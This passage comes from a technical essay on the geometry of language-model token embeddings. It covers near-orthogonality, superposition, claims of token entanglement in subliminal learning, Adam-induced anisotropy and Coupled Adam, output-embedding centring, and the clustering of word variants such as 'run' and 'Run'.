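| Optimised for the worst pair (formula) | – | about 0.025 |
| Random | 0.031 | about 0.09 |
| Llama 2 7B, input embeddings | 0.0645 | above 0.0645 |

Optimisation can therefore beat chance by a wide margin on the worst pair, and that part of the work is sound. But language models are trained to predict the next token, and that objective doesn't reward pushing the worst pair apart, since prediction works better when tokens like "cat" and "cats" are close together.

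Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for 40 million nearly orthogonal directions, using a more flexible version of the formula with four fitted constants. The simple formula gives 2.2 billion. Both formulas fit the optimised sets well, so the disagreement comes from extrapolating to more than a thousand times as many vectors as the optimiser handled.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the tolerance. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the capacity by more than 800,000. Guha acknowledges this, calls the two-standard-deviation threshold a heuristic, and warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable. Also, the model may not use every direction it has room for, and the tolerance comes from embeddings, so it may not apply to the features inside the model.

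Guha recommends the estimate for comparing models, but I would not trust it even for that.

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the older model's calculated capacity is almost 200 million times its successor's, simply because the older model's embeddings overlap more. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for millions of directions whose overlaps all stay within a few hundredths of zero, but that is a property of the space and doesn't show whether a model has learned such directions.

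### Overlaps in the output matrix

Guha's figures are for input embeddings. The main evidence on output embeddings comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), a paper on why larger models make better predictions.

Liu, Liu and Gore began with a version of the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. In this version, some features occur often and others rarely. They controlled how many features the network represented by adjusting a term that shrinks or lengthens the features' vectors during training.

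When the model represented only the most common features (weak superposition), its error depended on how often the neglected features occurred. When it represented all the features (strong superposition), its error was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the error comes from squared overlaps between feature vectors, which can't average much less than 1/d when there are many more vectors than dimensions.

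The toy network learned a better arrangement than chance. The vectors of common features had mean squared overlaps close to the Welch bound, and in most runs their overlaps were more uniform than those of random vectors. Rarer features had larger overlaps.

Liu, Liu and Gore computed the mean squared overlap between output embeddings in four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They report that it roughly follows 1/d, where d is the model's width, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also found that no output embedding had shrunk to zero length. Since the vocabulary is much larger than the width, they concluded that language models are in strong superposition, with tokens as the features.

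Both observations would also hold for an untrained model. Independent random vectors have a mean squared cosine of exactly 1/d, and a freshly initialised output matrix has no zero-length rows. Non-zero length is especially weak evidence that a token is well represented, because training updates even the output embeddings of tokens that never occur in the text. It would be more informative to test whether the overlaps are more uniform than expected by chance, a test that worked in the toy network.

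The 1/d pattern also fails in at least one model family, GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, so Luisto's statistics for the embeddings describe the output matrix too. The mean squared cosine, calculated as the squared mean of the cosines plus their squared standard deviation, is 0.076 for GPT-2 small and 0.098 for GPT-2 medium. It rises with width, while 1/d falls, and in the small model it is 58 times 1/d. Nearly all of the mean squared cosine comes from the direction that the embeddings share.

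Beyond the random baseline, the study therefore mainly describes how much overlaps add to the prediction loss. Across the four families, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the toy network's −1. But wider models are also deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore accept that the layers must also contribute to the loss.

### Many small overlaps at once

An overlap of 0.016 is negligible on its own, but a hidden state can contain many directions. Suppose it is the sum of k random unit vectors, and we project it onto another unit vector that isn't in the sum. Ideally the result would be 0, but each of the k vectors contributes a small random overlap with variance 1/d. The variances of independent terms add, so the result has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d).

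In 4,096 dimensions, 100 active directions produce false readings on inactive directions with a standard deviation of only 0.16, compared with a reading of about 1 for a direction that is present. But a model may have to pick the active directions out of tens of thousands of inactive ones, and the largest of 32,000 false readings is typically four standard deviations from zero. With 256 active directions, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the largest false reading is about 1, as strong as a genuine one. Near-orthogonality therefore lets a model store far more directions than it can use at once.

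In the toy network of Liu, Liu and Gore, squared error grew roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, as it should if variances add.

Interference is worse when the overlaps have a positive average, because the average's contribution grows with k, the number of active directions, instead of √k. If the average is 0.02, as in RoBERTa-base, 100 active directions add 2 to every projection. Subtracting a constant can't fully remove this offset, because it changes with the number of active directions.

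### Token entanglement

Researchers have proposed that overlaps between output embeddings also visibly affect behaviour. The proposal builds on *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model was trained on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned owls.

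Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some unrelated tokens have to share directions, because a model has more tokens than dimensions and its output embeddings can't all be perpendicular. In their explanation, if "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher model that gives "owl" a higher probability will also produce "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to produce "087" will become more likely to produce "owl". They called such tokens entangled.

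When Qwen 2.5 7B was told that it loved the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal, "owl", which had started at a probability of 1%, rose into the top five answers. With the number 23, "cat" went from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal were also more common in that animal's training data.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, one reader objected that having more tokens than dimensions doesn't force any large overlaps, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. By this argument, if "owl" and "087" overlap strongly, training must have caused it. Another commenter, Fabien Roger, pointed out that the experiments hadn't tested the geometric claim, and suggested comparing the cosine similarity between "owl" and "087" with that between "owl" and other numbers.

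A rough calculation shows how large an effect chance overlaps could have. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,110 number tokens and a width of 4,096. If its output embeddings were random, the number closest to "owl" would have a cosine of about 0.05 with it. If the embeddings also had similar lengths, moving the final hidden state along the "owl" embedding far enough to raise the logit of "owl" by 10 would raise that number's logit by 0.5, making it about 1.7 times as likely relative to an average number. That could leave a detectable trace in a dataset of 30,000 numbers. But raising the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90% takes a logit increase of 6.8. With a cosine of 0.05, the number's logit would have to rise by more than 130 to do that, so chance overlaps at the output can't explain the result for "cat".

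Training could have made particular overlaps larger, and two later studies tested whether the cosines predict the effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) compared 18 animals with all 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1. The correlation between an animal's cosine with a number and its score after a prompt about that number averaged 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model, which accounts for only about 4% and 1% of the variation.

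Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, found a correlation of only 0.069 across 56 animal–number pairs, but the pairs had already been chosen as entangled, which tends to weaken a correlation. A comparison of two versions of the same model is stronger evidence against the theory. The output geometry was almost identical before and after the model was trained to follow instructions, yet for 16 of 20 animals the effect appeared only afterwards, so the overlaps can't be sufficient for it. Chauhan also found that the most dramatic effects were relative increases for rare tokens, whose probability can grow a thousandfold and remain tiny.

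Selection may explain some of the rest. *Was It Owl a Dream*, a LessWrong post based on one night's work with Llama 3.2 1B, reports that a prompt about an animal shifts the logits of all numbers by similar amounts. For peacocks, the logits of the most affected numbers rose by about 9, while for octopuses even the most affected number's logit fell slightly. The supposedly entangled numbers were just the upper end of each animal's distribution.

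There is also evidence against entanglement as an explanation of subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's responses greatly reduced the transfer, even though it kept every number's frequency the same. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, concluded that transfer doesn't require entangled tokens and depends on a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

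Overlaps between output embeddings may still influence which preferences transfer most easily, even if they aren't what makes the transfer possible. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen 2.5 7B, the geometry of entangled tokens predicts which answer letters a student picks up most strongly. Velmurugan compared the Llama cosines with published results on how well 16 animal preferences transferred to students and found a rank correlation of 0.56, but it did not meet the study's threshold after correction for multiple tests.

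## Why do embeddings share a common direction, and what changes when it is removed?

In tied and output matrices, the common direction comes largely from Adam, the standard optimiser for training language models. Adam takes relatively large steps for rare tokens, which gradually moves the mean of the embeddings away from zero. In an untied model, subtracting the mean from the output embeddings changes the cosines between tokens but not the predicted probabilities. In a tied model, subtracting the mean also changes the input embeddings, so the probabilities can change.

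### From word vectors to the "narrow cone"

Researchers first noticed the common direction in older word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined word2vec, GloVe and several other sets of 300-dimensional vectors. In every set, the mean vector was between a sixth and a half as long as the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted the mean, the vectors still varied much more along about 10 directions than along the other 290, and the two directions with the most variation largely corresponded to word frequency.

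Mu and Viswanath then removed the mean and the two or three strongest directions. The cosines between the resulting vectors agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points out of 100 on average. Performance on analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" improved by only 0.4 points, since subtracting one word vector from another already cancels the mean.

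In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar pattern in transformers, whose embeddings seemed to crowd into a "narrow cone". *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo were anisotropic in every layer. Later papers often cite the two findings together, although the first concerns embeddings and the second hidden states. The difference matters because Ethayarajh also found that a single fixed vector per word explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states.

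Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that the embeddings form a cone mostly because they share a shift away from zero. When the researchers subtracted the mean embedding, the resulting vectors pointed almost equally in all directions.

### The length of the mean and the average cosine

For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine is practically the squared length of their mean. If they all have length L instead, and their mean is μ, this becomes:

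average cosine ≈ (‖μ‖ / L)²

If the mean embedding is 0.67 times as long as a typical embedding, the average cosine between embeddings is 0.45, but if it is only a tenth as long, the average cosine is a barely noticeable 0.01. In Mu and Viswanath's data, the ratio of the mean's length to a typical vector's length was 0.34 for word2vec and 0.54 for a separate set of skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, giving average cosines of about 0.11 and 0.29. The skip-gram vectors therefore shared a common direction about as strongly as GPT-2's embeddings do.

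The ratio is also roughly the cosine between an embedding and the mean. In GPT-2 it is 0.52, so a typical embedding is about 59 degrees away from the mean, which makes "narrow cone" a misleading name.

### The output gradient sums to zero

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log p_t, where p_t is the probability it gave to the correct next token t. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of token i is p_i − δ_it, where δ_it is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The logit is the dot product of the output embedding u_i and the final hidden state h, so the gradient for u_i is:

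g_i = (p_i − δ_it) h

If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second token is correct, the gradients are 0.67h, −0.76h and 0.09h. Gradient descent moves each embedding against its gradient, so the second embedding moves towards h and the other two move away from it.

Biś and colleagues blamed the displacement on this pattern, which they named the common enemy effect. At each text position, one embedding moves towards the hidden state and tens of thousands move away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out that this explanation ignores the sizes of the moves. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients cancel:

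Σ g_i = (Σ p_i − 1) h = 0

In the example, the gradients cancel, since 0.67 − 0.76 + 0.09 = 0. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the updates also cancel and the mean output embedding does not move. The common enemy effect can shift the mean only if something breaks this cancellation.

### How Adam breaks the cancellation

Adam keeps two running averages for each number in the matrix, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At each step it changes the number by −η m/√v, where η is the learning rate. The averages m still sum to zero over the vocabulary, but the updates don't, because v differs between tokens.

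Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found it roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, Adam therefore magnifies its gradients about 10 times as much. If the third token in the example is the rare one and Adam multiplies its gradient by 10, the sum becomes 0.67 − 0.76 + 0.90 = 0.81, and the embeddings move away from h on average.

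In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) derived an exact formula for how the mean embedding moves. In each dimension, the change at one step is −η times the covariance across the vocabulary between Adam's scaling factor (essentially 1/√v) and the running gradient. A rare token gets many small pushes away from the hidden states and an occasional strong pull towards one. The pull makes v large, so Adam damps it. As v decays over the following steps, Adam increasingly magnifies the pushes. As a result, the pushes outweigh the pulls across the vocabulary.

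These moves add up over training only if the hidden states themselves share a direction. If the hidden states pointed in opposite directions equally often, the moves would largely cancel.

Kar also worked out which optimisers keep the mean fixed, and tested 12 optimisers on a small classifier with 512 classes. Gradient descent with and without momentum, Shampoo and Muon changed the mean by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Adam, Adafactor, Lion and others changed it by at least 0.36. Developers who use Muon usually apply it to the hidden layers and train the output matrix with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so using Muon doesn't normally prevent the shift.

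Training settings also affect the common direction. Kar trained a small untied language model on artificial data and recorded the average logit, which tracks the mean embedding. The average logit stayed at 0 with gradient descent but fell to −46.8 with Adam. Weight decay limited the fall to −16.0, and a longer memory for v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, limited it to −8.5. These kinds of differences in training may explain why the embeddings of some tied models, such as RoBERTa-base, barely share a common direction.

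### Experiments with Coupled Adam

If unequal values of v cause the shift, giving every token the same v should prevent it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built Coupled Adam, an optimiser that replaces each token's v with the average over the vocabulary. They trained pairs of tied models that differed only in the optimiser for the embeddings. The results below are averages over three runs for the 125M and 760M models, but come from a single run for the 2.6B model. Arrows go from the standard Adam result to the Coupled Adam result.

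| Parameters, training tokens | Length of mean ÷ average length | Isotropy | Word-similarity correlation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | 0.67 → 0.01 | 0.31 → 0.94 | 0.15 → 0.55 | 3.14 → 3.12 |
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.57 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
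| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

The first column directly confirms this. Changing one term in the optimiser almost removed the common direction in the small models. Using plain gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings also removed it, but the loss was slightly higher than with Coupled Adam (3.00 against 2.97 for 125M parameters and 20 billion tokens).

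The benefits to the model are much less certain. Loss improved in most of the small runs, but the 2.6B model got worse on 52 billion tokens, and its improvement of 0.002 on 210 billion tokens is too small to mean much in a single run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that Coupled Adam helps when there is enough data, but the larger runs show only that it stops making the loss worse.

Even where the loss did improve, removing the common direction may not be the reason, because Coupled Adam also changes how individual rare tokens learn. In Kar's small untied model, Coupled Adam lowered the test loss from 3.603 to 3.499, although the mean output embedding can't affect such a model's predictions. Kar found a separate fault in how Adam trained this model. Tokens that appeared in fewer than about one batch in 20 ended up with roughly 7% of the probability they should have had (a geometric average),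 and Coupled Adam mostly corrected this. In large-scale pretraining, where a batch contains millions of tokens, the fault should affect only extremely rare tokens.

The scores in the isotropy column depend on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions, because they are computed with an exponential. They come from Z(c) = Σ exp(c · e_i), the sum that a softmax would have as its denominator if the hidden state were c. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk computed Z for a set of perpendicular directions c of length 1 and divided the smallest value by the largest, so a score of 1 means that Z is the same for all these directions. In one variant of Coupled Adam with larger steps for the embeddings, isotropy fell to 0.01 because the embeddings were about 22 units long instead of 4. Their mean was only 0.06 times as long as a typical embedding, which corresponds to an average cosine of about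 0.004.

### Untied input matrices

The argument about Adam applies to any matrix that feeds a softmax, including the output matrix of an untied model and the shared matrix of a tied one. It doesn't apply to an untied input matrix E, because tokens absent from the text get no gradient for Adam to amplify. The gradients on E also don't sum to zero, so its mean can move, and a common direction could still arise for another reason. The prediction is therefore only that untied input matrices should have a weaker common direction.

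In tied models, the output side should dominate the outcome. Lopardo and colleagues found support for this when they scaled up the input gradients while training a tied model, which made the shared matrix less biased towards the output side. The input gradients may also explain why Coupled Adam left a small shift in the 2.6B models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying is responsible but didn't test this.

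Shravan measured the common direction in the input embeddings of six models. The last column of the table below is an estimate based on the other two measurements and the formula for the average cosine.

| Model | Matrices | Length of mean | Average cosine | Typical embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | untied | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2 135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
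| Gemma 3 1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | untied | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | untied | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

The three tied models have the three highest average cosines, as predicted. But Gemma's 0.06 is hardly above GPT-OSS's 0.05, and the tied models are also the smallest.

Shravan instead concluded from the table that GPT-OSS 120B has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, leaving out SmolLM2. That figure is the ratio of two mean lengths, 21.99 and 0.35, and reflects how long the embeddings are. GPT-OSS's embeddings are roughly 100 times as long as Llama 3.2 1B's, but length doesn't affect the angles between them. By average cosine, GPT-OSS ranks fourth out of the six models.

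GPT-OSS has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying cannot have pulled all its embeddings in one direction, which was Shravan's suggested explanation for the supposed outlier. The parameter count OpenAI gives fits two matrices. OpenAI also includes the unembedding parameters, but not the embedding parameters, in its count of those active for each token, which makes sense only if the two are separate.

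Embeddings start out nearly perpendicular, and in the Coupled Adam experiments the common direction grew with training. Under standard Adam, the ratio in the 125M model rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.82 after 20 billion. This is a problem for Shravan's explanation of SmolLM2's high average cosine, which is that the model hadn't trained long enough to pull the tokens apart.

The average cosine of 0.05 also helps explain why GPT-OSS 120B was one of only two untied models in Guha's upper group, with a mean plus two standard deviations of 0.230. If the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation must be about 0.09, nearly five times the value for random vectors of that width. The model is in the upper group because its cosines are widely spread, so its place there doesn't contradict an account of why embeddings share a common direction.

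### Variation around the mean

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, attribute anisotropy to the geometry of language and the way gradients reinforce that geometry, rather than to the optimiser. They assume that the representations of related text lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. Near any given point, the surface is almost flat, so most variation is along it and little is perpendicular to it. The gradient of a weight matrix is built from the matrix's inputs, so training mostly strengthens the matrix's response to directions along the surface, and later gradients then favour these directions even more.

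To test this, Bernas and colleagues took hidden states from early in the training of ten models and found the few directions in which they varied most. They then compared the gradients along these directions with those along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the main directions had 59 times as much squared gradient per dimension early in training and 22 times as much late in training. The ratio was above 1 in most other cases too, though generally smaller in the EuroBERT models. Some imbalance is expected, because a gradient built from the inputs tends to be large wherever the inputs vary a lot. The test is better evidence that the imbalance exists than that it causes anisotropy.

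The two accounts mostly explain different things. Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean before measuring isotropy, and their score depends only on how evenly the vectors vary around it, so adding the same vector to every embedding would not change the score. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk explain the mean, and their score depends strongly on it.

Biś and colleagues found embeddings nearly isotropic around their mean, while Mu and Viswanath found word vectors far from it. These results seem to conflict, but they concern different vectors and also depend on how isotropy is measured. In the 125M model with 20 billion tokens, gradient descent gave embeddings with a nearly perfect isotropy score of 0.98. But the smallest singular value of the matrix was only 7.4% of the largest, compared with about 78% for a random matrix of the same shape, so a lot of uneven variation remains after removing the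 mean.

The accounts disagree about how much of the anisotropy the optimiser causes, at least in hidden states. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found anisotropic hidden states in models that read single characters or bytes, and those of ByT5 and CANINE-c were even more anisotropic than those of models with ordinary tokens. A vocabulary of bytes has far fewer rare entries than one of 50,000 tokens, so rare tokens are unlikely to be the whole cause there. These findings are not direct evidence about embedding matrices. Training models with Coupled Adam and measuring the variation in their hidden states would show how far the optimiser's influence extends.

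### Adding one vector to every output embedding

Adding the same vector a to every row of an untied output matrix changes each logit from u_s · h to u_s · h + a · h. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(a · h), which cancels. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

The gradients don't change either. The gradient that flows back into h is Σ (p_i − δ_it) u_i. Adding a to every u_i adds Σ (p_i − δ_it) a, which is zero because the p_i and the δ_it each sum to 1. The rest of the model therefore trains the same way whatever the mean output embedding is.

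The average cosine in an untied output matrix is partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes the cosines without changing any token's probability in any context. For example, if the output embeddings have length 1 and a mean of zero, their average cosine is about 0. Adding the same vector of length 3 to all of them raises it to about 9/10. Centred cosines stay the same, so they are the better choice for an untied output matrix.

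Weight decay is one exception, because it penalises long embeddings and so favours a mean vector with a small norm. Gemma 2 is another, because it passes each logit through a function that keeps it between −30 and 30, and adding a constant before this function changes the differences between logits. The argument also fails for input embeddings, whether or not they are tied to the output embeddings, because adding a vector to every row of E changes the input to the first layer.

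### Removing the mean during training

A mean that doesn't affect the predictions in exact arithmetic can still cause rounding errors in a computer. The average logit is the dot product of μ and h, so a long mean can make all the logits large, and rounding errors tend to be bigger for large numbers. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers that to 0.091. If the logits had been 0.5 and 0, the same number format could have stored them exactly.

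As a remedy, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the mean from all output embeddings after every training step, or add a small penalty on the mean's squared length. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, the highest 1,000 times the lowest, and measured how far the loss rose on average above its best value. For the largest untied model, the average rise was 0.412 without any remedy, 0.109 with z-loss (the most common remedy, which penalizes the softmax denominator) and 0.061 with centring. Limiting the logits as in Gemma 2 gave 0.073, which Stollenwerk and colleagues regard as equal to centring in effectiveness.

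In untied models, this benefit can come only from avoiding rounding errors, because centring would change nothing in exact arithmetic. Tied models gave similar results, although centring has the side effect of shifting their input embeddings.

### What centring does to the cosines

Researchers can also leave the model alone and subtract the mean from a copy of the embeddings before comparing tokens. This is safe for any matrix. If all embeddings have the same length and lean equally far towards the mean, the effect on the cosines is simple:

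centred cosine ≈ (raw cosine − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the average raw cosine. In GPT-2, with m = 0.27, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.45, a raw cosine of 0.27 becomes 0, and a raw cosine of 0.10 becomes −0.23. Two tokens with a positive raw cosine can thus be less alike than an average pair.

Centring brings the average cosine close to zero in any model, so an average near zero after centring is not evidence that embeddings are nearly orthogonal. The standard deviation is more informative. By the same formula, GPT-2's rises from 0.054 to about 0.074, twice the random baseline of 0.036. Centring therefore leaves GPT-2's embeddings much closer to perpendicular than their original average of 74 degrees, but still less so than random vectors.

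If the formula were exact, centring would not change which of two pairs is more similar, or the correlation with human ratings. An equal lean toward the common direction in all tokens therefore can't explain why that correlation is 0.05 under standard Adam and 0.57 under Coupled Adam. Word frequency is a likelier cause. Under standard Adam, embedding length had a correlation of −0.66 with token frequency, so rare tokens tended to have longer vectors, as expected if Adam had pushed them further from zero. Two rare words then have a high raw cosine regardless of their meanings.

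Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used raw cosines for both optimisers, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after centring the embeddings from standard Adam. Centring probably wouldn't remove all the frequency information, since Mu and Viswanath found more of it in the directions in which embeddings vary most around the mean. Some researchers therefore also whiten the embeddings, which makes the variation equal in all directions.

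## Why do variants of the same word have high dot products?

Variants such as "run", " run" and "Run" occur in similar contexts, so training moves their embeddings in similar directions. The cosine between two variants is typically around 0.4 or 0.5. If both embeddings have the same length, their dot product is therefore almost half the dot product of either one with itself. The dot product of " run" with most other tokens is close to zero. Each word has few variants, so their high dot products barely affect averages over all pairs of tokens.

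### How one word becomes several tokens

Most tokeniser vocabularies are based on frequency. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Joining the space to the word after it saves a token at almost every word, so " run" becomes an entry. "run" becomes a separate entry because it also appears without a space before it, such as after a bracket or quotation mark. "Run" comes from the starts of sentences and ".run" from program code.

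Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted word variants in cl100k, a tokeniser that OpenAI released in 2022. A word can have six forms: lower-case, capitalised or all capitals, each with or without a leading space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens, in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 of these have all six. Thousands of other words are a single token in one form and several tokens in another, so they have no pair of vectors to compare.

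*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much vocabularies would shrink if tokens that differ only in spacing, capitals or a plural "s" were counted as one. The reduction ranged from 35% for Llama 1 and 2 to 46% for Claude 2.1.

Each of these tokens starts training with its own random vector, so "run" and "Run" begin almost perpendicular. Rabe (2026) points out in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that the model has to learn that the different forms belong to the same word.

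### The nearest neighbours of "run"

For each of 20 words, Shravan listed the five tokens with the highest centred cosines in the input embeddings of six models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion. The words came in four families of five, such as "run", "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran". A listed token counted as a variant if it differed from the original word only in spaces, punctuation or capitalisation.

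In DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 120B, all five neighbours of "run" were variants of "run", and none was "running", "runner" or "ran". Variants made up 46% of the neighbours over all 20 words and six models, and 68% in the two families that Shravan considers clean, the "run" family and five words ending in "-tion". Some words in the other two families, such as "magnetized", consist of several tokens. Shravan averaged the embeddings of those tokens, so the neighbours partly reflect a token that several of the words share. With random embeddings, almost none of the neighbours were variants.

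The pattern doesn't depend much on tying. The average share of variants was 48% in the three tied models and 44% in the three untied ones, if GPT-OSS counts as untied.

The 68% is a rough figure because the clean families contain only ten words. The metric is also loose, because it counts every neighbour that isn't a variant as an "escape" from the clustering, even if it is unrelated to the original word. A list of five neighbours is too short to show that "running" is far from "run", because five variants of "run" could fill it and leave "running" in sixth place at best. In ten-neighbour lists from a small GPT-2 model that Shravan trained, 28% of the neighbours were genuine relatives of the word and only about 10% were variants.

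Rankings don't show how large the cosines are, either. If DeepSeek V3's token embeddings were random vectors, the closest one to a given token would have a cosine of only about 0.05, so a variant could rank first with a fairly low cosine. Shravan gives only one value, about 0.5 for "run" and "RUN", which is far above 0.05.

Guha found each token's nearest neighbour and counted how often each token was the nearest neighbour of another. Some tokens are hubs, the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, which are mostly variants and inflected forms, as with "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Tokens with related meanings but different spellings, such as "cat" and "dog", overlap less. Guha suggests that "cat" and "dog" both lean towards a direction for animals instead of directly towards each other, but calls this speculative.

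### Similar contexts, similar updates

The model receives only token IDs, so shared letters don't explain why variants are close. "run" and "RUN" don't even share any bytes, since computers store capitals under different codes. When Shravan built embeddings directly from each token's bytes, the neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek's vocabulary were "rund", "ru", "runner", "ron" and "runs", which are very different from its neighbours in the learned embeddings.

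Learned embeddings contain some information about spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained classifiers to read a token's letters from its embedding. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifiers identified the first character with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell steadily for later characters. An ordinary embedding matrix can learn this information only from how tokens are used.

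Two tokens tend to get similar input embeddings if one could replace the other without changing the surrounding text. Whenever " run" occurs in the training text, the errors in the model's later predictions produce a gradient for the " run" row of E. If "Run" could stand in the same place and be followed by the same words, its row would get a similar gradient. Over many occurrences, the two rows receive similar updates.

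A simple model shows how far this can take them. Suppose two embeddings start as unrelated random vectors of length A and training adds the same vector of length M to both, perpendicular to the starting vectors. Then:

cosine = M² / (A² + M²)

The cosine is 0.5 if the shared movement is as long as the starting vectors, and 0.8 if it is twice as long.

This suggests that variants should align more slowly in an untied input matrix than in an output matrix. In the untied OLMo-1B, the input embeddings had an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values after 20,000 steps, so only about 24% of their squared length (1 − 0.87²) came from movement in new directions. By the formula, two variants could then have a cosine of at most about 0.24, compared with 0.69 for the output embeddings. Frequent words get more updates, so they would have moved further than average. Variants could also move towards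 each other's starting vectors, which the formula leaves out.

For output embeddings, what matters is whether the model predicts the two tokens in the same contexts. The output gradient pulls the correct token's embedding towards the final hidden state, so tokens that are correct after similar text move towards similar hidden states. The softmax makes the end result more precise. For two tokens with output embeddings u₁ and u₂:

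ln(P₁ / P₂) = (u₁ − u₂) · h

If one token were always twice as likely as the other, the dot product of h and u₁ − u₂ would have to be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every hidden state h. The difference u₁ − u₂ would then have to be perpendicular to every direction in which the hidden states vary. Hidden states vary in very many directions, so the two embeddings would be almost the same.

*Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) uses these similarities to merge redundant tokens such as "What", "what" and " what". It groups a model's output embeddings into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average.

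Older word vectors follow a similar rule. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec approximately fits the following dot products, where w is the vector of a word and c is the vector of a context word that may appear near it:

w · c ≈ ln(P(c | w) / P(c)) − constant

The fraction measures how much more often the context word appears near the word than in text overall. Suppose "marathon" is eight times as common near "run" as in text overall, and also eight times as common near "Run". Then the vectors of both words should have a dot product of ln 8 ≈ 2.1, minus the constant, with the context vector of "marathon", even though "run" is far more frequent than "Run". If two words have the same fraction for every context word, their vectors should have the same dot product with every context vector, so they can differ very little.

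### Exact duplicates and natural variants

Schäfer and colleagues tested whether similar contexts are enough to produce high dot products. They copied every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary, then randomly replaced each token in the training text with its copy half the time. The two versions had different IDs and starting vectors but the same meaning and use. They then trained a GPT-2-style model with 768 dimensions on 1.2 billion tokens. The model's parameter count implies that its input and output embeddings were untied.

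After training, the average cosine between the input embeddings of twins was about 0.8. It was higher for frequent tokens, and further experiments showed that it depended on how often the rarer twin occurred. Twins' word2vec vectors, trained on the same text, were even more closely aligned, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

The model also treated the twins as interchangeable. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on language tasks using only one twin from each pair, with the embeddings frozen, and then tested it on the other twins. Its accuracy was 71% with either set of twins.

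However, learning the same thing twice made the model with duplicates use its data less efficiently. It performed about as well as a normal model trained on 85% of the data. That is still much better than a normal model trained on half the data, which is the performance one might expect if nothing learned about one twin had helped with the other.

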